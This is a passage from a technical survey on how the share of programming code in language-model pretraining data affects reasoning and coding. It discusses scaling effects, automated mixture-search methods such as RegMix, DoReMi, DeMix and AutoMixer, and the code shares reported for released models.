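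The studies that support a high code share tend to use small models with hundreds of tokens per parameter, while those that found losses tend to use larger models with a few dozen. Because model size and tokens per parameter mostly vary together, the table can't separate their effects. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* trained models of two sizes with about the same number of tokens per parameter. The HellaSwag losses from Python looked somewhat smaller in its larger models, though a probable bad run in their baseline makes this uncertain.

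### Do small experiments predict large models?

Developers often choose a mixture by training small models and assuming that the best mixture for a small model will also be best for a large one. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) calls this rank invariance. The mixture-search method *RegMix* depends on this assumption, which can fail for several reasons.

One is that the small run repeats its data less often. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, studied mixtures of abundant web text with a small, high-quality source. If the whole run has T tokens, a share h of them comes from the small source, and that source contains n tokens, then the model reads it

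T × h / n

times. A test run with a sixteenth of the tokens therefore repeats the source only a sixteenth as often at the same share. A share that looks excellent in the test run can mean dozens of repetitions in the full one, where further passes add little.

The team tested this with five model sizes from 30 million to 1.17 billion parameters, using about 117 million tokens of Wikipedia articles as the small source. For the largest model, the mixture that was best in the shortest run differed from the true best by 85 percentage points. When they also cut the Wikipedia data to a sixteenth of its size, so that the model repeated it as often as in the full run, the error fell to 10 points. But for the smallest model, this correction raised the error from 25 points to 55.

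The same arithmetic applies to the code share, although Zhou and colleagues didn't use code and judged mixtures by loss on the small source rather than by reasoning tests. Aryabumi and colleagues had 139 billion tokens of programming files. A 25% share of a 200-billion-token run would use about a third of them once. In a run of 10 trillion tokens, the same share would need 18 passes through them. A developer with that much compute and no more code than this would probably do better with a smaller share, regardless of which share worked best for small models.

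Code can also be too hard for small models to learn well. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) argues that automated searches using tiny models work for general skills but tend to become inaccurate when developers also want to optimize mathematics and code, because tiny models train too little on these tasks.

A third possibility is that the benefit of mixing fades as models grow. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) tested the reverse case, whether adding ordinary language helps a model at code, by comparing pure code with two mixtures, one 70% code and the other 30%. Some ordinary language helped the smallest models when code was scarce, but the advantage had almost vanished by 0.94 billion parameters. If code helps with language in the same way, by making up for a lack of data or capacity, its benefit could also fade. No one has tested this at several model sizes with a text-only baseline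 at each.

The effect of code on coding itself seems much more stable. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (2026) compared families of models trained with and without code and mathematics. The models trained on both predicted the solutions to HumanEval and MBPP problems better at every size.

Fan and colleagues report a direct example of a reversal with model size, though it concerns web text. Switching from RefinedWeb to FineWeb-Edu raised the average on the inference tests by 5.0 points at 240 million parameters and lowered it by 4.4 points at 1 billion. Their advice to test mixtures at several sizes is sensible, but this example is weak evidence for it. The code collection changed along with the web collection, and scores on these tests were close to guessing. A quarter of the average comes from CommitmentBank, which has only 56 questions. Fan and colleagues describe the reversal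 as persisting, but in their accuracy table for the fine-tuned larger models, FineWeb-Edu is 0.9 points ahead again.

Some developers now use formulas that let the best mixture depend on model size. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) describes a formula fitted to mixture-of-experts models with up to 7 billion parameters and then applied to a model with 55 billion, of which 1.2 billion are active for each token. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes an extrapolation to a model about 20 times as large as any in the fit and to about 340 times as many tokens. The K2-Horizon developers expected web text to become more valuable as models grow, which would lower the best code share.

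### Multi-step reasoning and reinforcement learning

In most of the tests in these studies, a model chooses between short answers. The right amount of code could be different for models that write out long chains of reasoning, which people now often use.

The evidence on harder problems is limited because the models are too small to solve many of them. Zhao and colleagues included the 2025 AIME, on which their 32-expert model scored 2.9% with code and 1.7% without, and their 16-expert model scored 0.4% with code and 1.0% without. These scores are too low to show which mixture is better. GSM8K problems require several steps of arithmetic, and some results on them are better with code while others are better without it.

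Training after pretraining makes the comparison even harder. Developers usually fine-tune a reasoning model and then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards it for reaching correct answers. Fan and colleagues stopped after fine-tuning, and none of the other studies in the table of model sizes tested how the pretraining code share affects a model after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning could erase the small differences between mixtures, as the cooldown erased most of code's advantage in the Cohere experiments. It could also enlarge them if it mainly strengthens skills that a model already has.

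*Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment with a suitable design, but it tested reasoning-style data instead of code. Its team pretrained four models on a trillion tokens each, one without such data and three with different versions of it. They then evaluated models after fine-tuning and again after reinforcement learning, on tests that included AIME, GSM8K and GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. At the end of pretraining, every model with reasoning data was ahead of the one without. The best, trained on a large and varied collection, led it by 28.4% on mathematics and 9% on code. A smaller collection of higher quality helped only modestly.

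## Automated mixture search and the code shares developers use

A developer would have to train 8,008 models to try every mixture of seven data sources in steps of ten percentage points. Developers instead train models on a sample of mixtures, fit a function that predicts a model's score from the proportions of its data, and use the mixture with the best predicted score. This search chooses the code share together with all the other shares. The code share it chooses depends heavily on the goal the developer sets, so it is not a general measurement of how much code is best.

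### Predicting scores from proportions

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RegMix*, describe a simple version of this method. They used 17 sources from the Pile, including GitHub, and worked in four steps:

1. Draw 512 random mixtures and train a model with 1 million parameters on each, for 1 billion tokens. The draws roughly follow the size of each source, but any share from 0% to 100% can occur.
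2. Measure the quantity to optimize on each small model, such as its loss on a held-out set of documents.
3. Fit a regression that predicts this quantity from the proportions.
4. Predict the result for a very large number of new mixtures, average the 100 best, and train the large model on that average. A million predictions take less than ten seconds on a processor.

The simplest regression is linear:

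predicted target = ω₀ + ω₁x₁ + ω₂x₂ + … + ωₙxₙ

where xᵢ is the share of source i and the ω's are fitted coefficients. This formula can't find a best code share between the extremes. Suppose the target is a loss and the coefficients are −0.5 for web text and +0.2 for code (invented figures). Moving ten points of the mixture from web text to code then raises the predicted loss by 0.07, whether code goes from 0% to 10% or from 80% to 90%. The best prediction is always a mixture of a single source. Liu, Zheng and colleagues therefore also fitted decision trees, which can represent a peak in the middle.

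To check the method, they trained 64 models with 1 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens each. The trees' predicted ranking of these mixtures had a correlation of 0.97 with the true ranking, compared with 0.88 for the linear formula. Training all 512 small models took about 2% of the computation needed to train one large model. Unlike the regression over 92 released models, this regression uses models that differ only in their mixture, so only the mixture can explain the differences in their results.

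The high correlation comes partly from including some very bad mixtures. HellaSwag scores ranged from 33.0 to 43.4 across the 64 large models, and telling mixtures that far apart from each other is much easier than ranking two good ones. The check also used loss on a web crawl as the quantity to predict. A search with that target will favor web text, and it gives little evidence about whether code helps a model reason.

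### Methods that minimize loss

*Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) writes the general problem as choosing the weights h that minimize

Σᵢ wᵢ Lᵢ(h; N, D)

for a model with N parameters trained on D tokens. Lᵢ is the loss on domain i, and wᵢ is how much the developer cares about that domain.

Many automated methods minimize a loss of this kind because it is cheap to measure throughout training. One example is *DoReMi* (2023), which uses a small proxy model and a reference model trained beforehand. During the proxy's training, the method increases the weight of the domains on which the proxy is furthest behind the reference. In symbols, it looks for parameters θ and weights α that solve

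min over θ, max over α of Σᵢ αᵢ [Lᵢ(θ) − Lᵢ(reference)]

On the Pile, the method cut GitHub's weight from 4.27% to 1.79% with a 280-million-parameter proxy and to 1.29% with a 1-billion-parameter proxy. Code is fairly predictable, so a proxy probably catches up with the reference on it early, and the method then moves weight elsewhere. The proxy's size mattered much more for web text, where the weight of the Pile's main web crawl rose from 11% to 61% with the smaller proxy but only to 12% with the larger one. The objective doesn't include any reasoning or coding test, so the low code weight isn't evidence that code fails to help with either.

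Rubin (2026), in *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code*, tested what happens when a loss-based method controls a source that matters for coding. General Python files always made up 70% of the tokens. The other 30% came from three sources: OpenCodeInstruct, a collection of programming questions with answers; 12 generated puzzles that resemble steps in a program; and 15 standard probes, such as copying or reversing a sequence. After a short fine-tuning, Rubin measured how many of HumanEval's 164 problems a model solved at least once in 20 attempts.

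When the 30% contained only OpenCodeInstruct and the puzzles, the results were:

| OpenCodeInstruct, share of the 30% | Puzzles, share of the 30% | HumanEval problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 15.9% |
| 25% | 75% | 18.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 20.7% |
| 75% | 25% | 22.6% |
| 100% | 0% | 19.5% |

A model trained on Python files alone scored 16.5%.

Rubin then used a scheduler, ADO, to set the proportions. Every 1,000 training steps, ADO estimates how much the loss on each source would fall over the next 1,000 steps and samples more from the sources with the largest expected drop. It cut OpenCodeInstruct from 25% or 50% of the slice to less than 5% within 5,000 steps. By the end of training the share was 1.2% to 1.4%, or about 0.4% of all training tokens. The models scored 2.4, 4.9 and 11.0 points lower than models that kept the same starting mixture throughout. In two longer runs, ADO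 began raising OpenCodeInstruct's share again at around step 90,000, but the main runs ended at step 60,000.

These losses range from only four problems to 18. The fine-tuning stage also used OpenCodeInstruct, so pretraining on it partly prepared the model for fine-tuning. A fixed mixture with 25% OpenCodeInstruct and 50% standard probes scored 20.1%, the same as one with 50% OpenCodeInstruct, so the source may matter less than the table suggests. The experiment included no natural-language test, but it suggests a weakness in the method, since a small near-term drop in loss is a poor guide to how much a source will help later.

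### How the best mixture moves with scale

A search with small models is useful only if its answer holds for the large one. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, mostly at Apple, fitted formulas that include the mixture, the model size and the number of tokens together. Their simpler formula, which they call additive, is

loss = E + 1 / (Σᵢ Cᵢ hᵢ^γᵢ) + A / N^α + B / D^β

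Here hᵢ is the share of source i, Cᵢ measures how useful the source is for the target, and γᵢ controls how quickly its returns diminish. The last two terms shrink as the model and the token budget grow. Only the second term contains the mixture, so the best mixture is the same at every scale.

If every source has the same γ below 1, the best share of source i is proportional to Cᵢ^(1/(1−γ)). With γ = ½, that is Cᵢ², which gives the toy formula's best share, B² / (A² + B²). The toy formula is therefore a special case of a law that researchers have fitted to the losses of real models, but not to their reasoning scores.

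Their other formula, the joint law, lets A and B depend on the mixture too. For example, with two sources, text and code, B could be b_text(1 − m) + b_code m, where m is the code share. The derivative with respect to m then has an extra term, (b_code − b_text) / D^β. If b_code is smaller, so that a model needs fewer tokens to learn what it can from code, this term raises the best code share when the budget D is small, and the best share falls as D grows. If b_code is larger, the best share rises with the budget. Since the law allows either direction, only measurements can show which one occurs.

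The published evidence doesn't settle whether the best code share changes with scale. Shukor and colleagues found that the best weights did change with scale for models trained on images and text, where documents that interleave the two became less important as the token budget grew. For ordinary language models, they fitted the additive and joint laws to runs with 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters and tested them on models with 3 billion and 7 billion. The additive law predicted the loss on GitHub code with an average error of 1.2%, against 2.5% for the joint law. It also did better on four of the other six sources, though its average error over all seven was slightly higher because it did badly on Wikipedia. This is mild evidence that the best mixture for language models doesn't change much in that range.

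They then trained four 7-billion-parameter models on 150 billion tokens each. Two used mixtures from the additive law, one chosen to minimize the average loss over the training sources and the other to minimize the loss on a small set of high-quality instruction examples. The third gave all seven sources equal weight, so GitHub made up 14%, and the fourth used the collection's standard proportions.

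| Mixture | HellaSwag | PIQA | WinoGrande | ARC, harder half | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average loss | 72 | 79 | 65 | 40 | 32 |
| Lowest loss on instruction examples | 72 | 79 | 65 | 40 | 37 |
| Equal weights | 70 | 78 | 65 | 40 | 30 |
| Standard proportions | 71 | 79 | 65 | 43 | 25 |

The mixture made a large difference to academic knowledge but almost none to the natural-language reasoning benchmarks, where all mixtures scored within three points of each other.

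Two papers whose results are not about code find that the best mixture changes more with scale. *AutoScale* (2024) describes two mixtures, one tuned for 0.3 billion training tokens and one for 1.2 billion, whose ranking reversed when the budget changed. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) uses a formula in which the recommended share of a scarce source depends on both the total budget and how much of that source exists.

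### DeMix

Recent systems that balance several abilities mostly score their candidates on benchmarks instead of loss. One is DeMix, the method in *Decouple Searching from Training*, from researchers at the Chinese company Xiaohongshu and two universities. It avoids training a separate model for each mixture. The team trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens of general text, then continued training seven copies of it, each on a different dataset: one general, three of mathematics and three of code. They averaged the copies' parameters with weights α₁ to α₇ and treated the result as a stand-in for a model trained on a mixture with those proportions:

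Θ_mix = Σᵢ αᵢ Θᵢ

Averaging costs almost nothing, so the team could test hundreds of mixtures and fit a tree regression to the results, as in RegMix.

The search optimized a model's average rank on three equally weighted groups of tests: five natural-language benchmarks, two coding benchmarks and two mathematics benchmarks. The best mixture put 31.4% of the weight on the three code datasets. But the team had mixed every dataset with an equal amount of general text, so the actual code share is 15.7%. In the last stage of their published training collection, 314 billion of the 1,996 billion tokens are code, which confirms this share.

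RegMix and a similar method called CLIMB searched for mixtures of the same data with the same objective. CLIMB samples new mixtures near the best ones found so far. The table shows some of the resulting mixtures and the scores of a model trained directly on each. The code shares count half of each code dataset as general text.

| Search | Code share | Five natural-language tests | Two coding tests | Average rank among 96 reference models |
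|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIMB, 28 proxies | 4% | 59.2 | 20.0 | 30.0 |
| CLIMB, 56 proxies | 6% | 58.7 | 21.1 | 27.7 |
| RegMix, 112 proxies | 10% | 58.7 | 19.1 | 38.0 |
| DeMix, 448 proxies | 15% | 58.8 | 22.6 | 27.7 |
| DeMix, 224 proxies | 16% | 58.8 | 22.5 | 24.0 |
| DeMix, 56 proxies | 19% | 58.6 | 21.8 | 29.3 |

Searches over the same data with the same goal produced code shares from 4% to 19%, depending on the search method and its settings. Over that range, the average score on the five natural-language tests differs by only 0.6 points, and that average has a standard error of about half a point from chance alone. The coding scores differ by 3.5 points.

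Ranking the models hides how small the differences in their natural-language scores are. A mixture that scored 59.0 on those tests ranked 9th among the reference models, and one that scored 58.1 ranked 94th, close to last. With scores this close, the natural-language third of the objective may have been mostly noise.

The proxies were also bad at predicting how mixtures would rank on the natural-language tests. Proxies trained on 2 billion tokens had a rank correlation with the reference models of 0.85 for mathematics and 0.60 for coding, but only 0.12 for the natural-language tests. Among the best quarter of mixtures, no method's correlation on those tests exceeded 0.40, and the merged proxies that DeMix used for its final search had a correlation of zero. The mathematics and coding tests probably had the most influence on which mixture was chosen.

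Merging may also push the code share up. In a check with one mathematics dataset and one code dataset, models trained directly on mixtures that were 20% and 80% code data scored 25.1 and 30.9 on coding, while the merged versions scored 15.4 and 30.1. Merging therefore exaggerated the benefit of a larger code share, which fits DeMix arriving at 12% to 19% code while the methods with trained proxies arrived at 4% to 10%. Despite this bias, DeMix's best mixture had the best average rank when the team trained on it directly.

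The 15.7% code share applies only to the last of three stages in the DeMix collection. Code makes up 7% of the first stage, 14% of the second and about 10% of all 22 trillion tokens. The 7% isn't an optimum, because in the first stage the team used every token of code it had exactly once and repeated much of the best general text. These shares count synthetic programs, rewritten programs and instruction examples as code. Plain source files make up only about 4% of the last stage.

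### AutoMixer

Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) covers two models built for coding agents, which are systems that work through long programming tasks on their own. Poolside chose the mixture for the smaller one, Laguna XS.2, with a method called AutoMixer. It trained about 60 proxy models with roughly 0.5 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens each, using mixtures of more than 50 groups of data. It then fitted a separate function fⱼ for each ability (coding, mathematics, science knowledge, commonsense and general knowledge) and minimized

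−Σⱼ wⱼ fⱼ(x) + λ KL(x ‖ x₀)

where x is the mixture, wⱼ is the weight on ability j and x₀ is a mixture that Poolside's staff had designed by hand. The KL term, which also appeared in the expert-routing comparison, penalizes mixtures that differ from x₀. Poolside also capped how far any mixture could move from x₀, so the resulting code share partly reflects its staff's starting guess.

The final mixture is 30.6% raw code, 25.4% a group labeled "synthetic/code-text", and 25.2% web text. Code's share is therefore 31% if only raw code counts and 56% if the whole code-text group counts too. Poolside puts synthetic data at about 13% of the mixture, so at least roughly half of the code-text group must not be synthetic.

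Before using the mixture, Poolside compared it with the hand-designed one on a model with 3 billion parameters and 1.5 trillion tokens. These are relative changes:

| Test | Change with the optimized mixture |
|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (coding) | +43% |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | +39% |
| GSM8K | +41% |
| MATH | +25% |
| HellaSwag | −1.3% |
| PIQA | −0.9% |
| WinoGrande | −1.4% |
| ARC, harder half | −6.8% |

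Scores on all four tests of commonsense and science fell slightly, which Poolside expected because it had optimized mainly for coding. The result shows that a developer with coding goals will accept a mixture that is a little worse at natural-language reasoning. It doesn't show that a larger code share caused the losses, because the search changed dozens of proportions at once and the hand-designed mixture may also have contained a lot of code.

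### MobileLLM-R2

*MobileLLM-R2* (Zhao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2.5-billion-parameter model from Meta, designed to run on phones. The team's method proposes mixtures without training any models. It scores sample documents by how much their short word sequences overlap with those in a target set, accepts or rejects documents accordingly, and weights each source by its share of the accepted documents. The team then trained a small model on 50 billion tokens for each candidate mixture and kept the best.

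They judged candidates by average accuracy across six equally weighted categories: knowledge, science, commonsense, mathematics, general reasoning and code. They also required the model to keep its "sampling lift", the extra success it gets from 16 attempts at a problem instead of one, because they found that sampling lift predicts how much later training can improve the model.

Coding therefore had only a sixth of the weight, and the mixture has little code. Two sources of programs make up 3.5% of the 1.2 trillion pretraining tokens, or 4.4% with the parts of a mathematics collection that contain code. Another 15.8% is what the team calls bridge data, synthetic documents that connect one field with another. One of the three kinds of bridge data explains code in ordinary language, but the team doesn't report each kind's share.

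In one comparison, adding bridge data raised scores on all 19 benchmarks, by 1.3 points on average and by 2.3 points on HellaSwag. This weakly supports the idea that mixed code and text helps more than pure code. The support is weak because the bridge documents came from mathematics, Stack Exchange, Wikipedia and educational pages, and explanations of code may be a small part of them.

After pretraining came two phases of 105 billion tokens each, which the team calls mid-training, with 27.6% and 39.2% code. Over the whole 1.4 trillion tokens, the code share is about 8%. The scores changed as follows:

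| After | Code share of the phase | Mathematics share | Commonsense | MMLU | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 3.5% | not stated as one figure | 61.0 | 58.9 | 51.2 | 44.2 |
| Mid-training, phase 1 | 27.6% | 15.1% | 60.7 | 61.0 | 43.3 | 52.2 |
| Mid-training, phase 2 | 39.2% | 49.0% | 56.7 | 54.4 | 43.9 | 54.2 |

Commonsense scores held up when code rose to 28% for a short phase, then fell by four points in the next phase. But in that phase general web text also dropped from 37% to 7% and the share of mathematics tripled, so code is only one of several possible causes. Even on coding, the two tests gave conflicting results about whether the extra code helped.

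The team accepted these losses because it wanted to build an agent. It fitted a regression that uses test scores from pretraining to predict how well the finished model will use software tools. Coding scores carried 38% of the weight, more than any other category. This is a correlation within a single training run, but it gives developers of agents a reason, unrelated to HellaSwag or WinoGrande, to add code.

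The code share rises with the weight each of the three systems gave to coding. MobileLLM-R2 gave it a sixth of the weight and has a code share of about 4%, DeMix gave it a third and has about 16%, and Laguna probably gave it more and has at least 31%. The toy formula predicts this order, since valuing coding more raises the best code share. But the systems also differ in data, size and method, so they can't confirm the formula, and none of them searched for the best share for natural-language reasoning alone.

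### Code shares in released models

Some developers publish the share of code in the pretraining data of their finished models. Aryabumi and colleagues give the figures for Llama 2 and Llama 3.

| Model | Developer and year | Code share | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | Google, 2022 | 5% | Whole pretraining mixture |
| Llama 2 | Meta, 2023 | 4.5% | Whole pretraining mixture |
| Llama 3 | Meta, 2024 | 17% | Whole pretraining mixture |
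| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face, 2025 | 12% | First and longest stage |
| HyperCLOVA X 32B Think | Naver, 2026 | 12% to 25% | Four stages, lowest first |
| Laguna XS.2 | Poolside, 2026 | 31%, or up to 56% | Raw code, or with code-text and synthetic data |
| MobileLLM-R2 | Meta, 2026 | 3.5%, then 28% and 39% | Pretraining, then two short phases |

Newer models tend to have higher code shares, but the highest and lowest shares in the table both date from 2026. Over these years developers put much more emphasis on coding and agents, and the supply of usable code grew as they learned to generate and rewrite it. Either change would raise the code share even if code did not improve ordinary reasoning.

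Llama 3 shows that a large model trained on trillions of tokens can reason well when 17% of its pretraining data is code. The code shares these developers report cannot show that code helped, because none of the developers has published a text-only version of its model for comparison.
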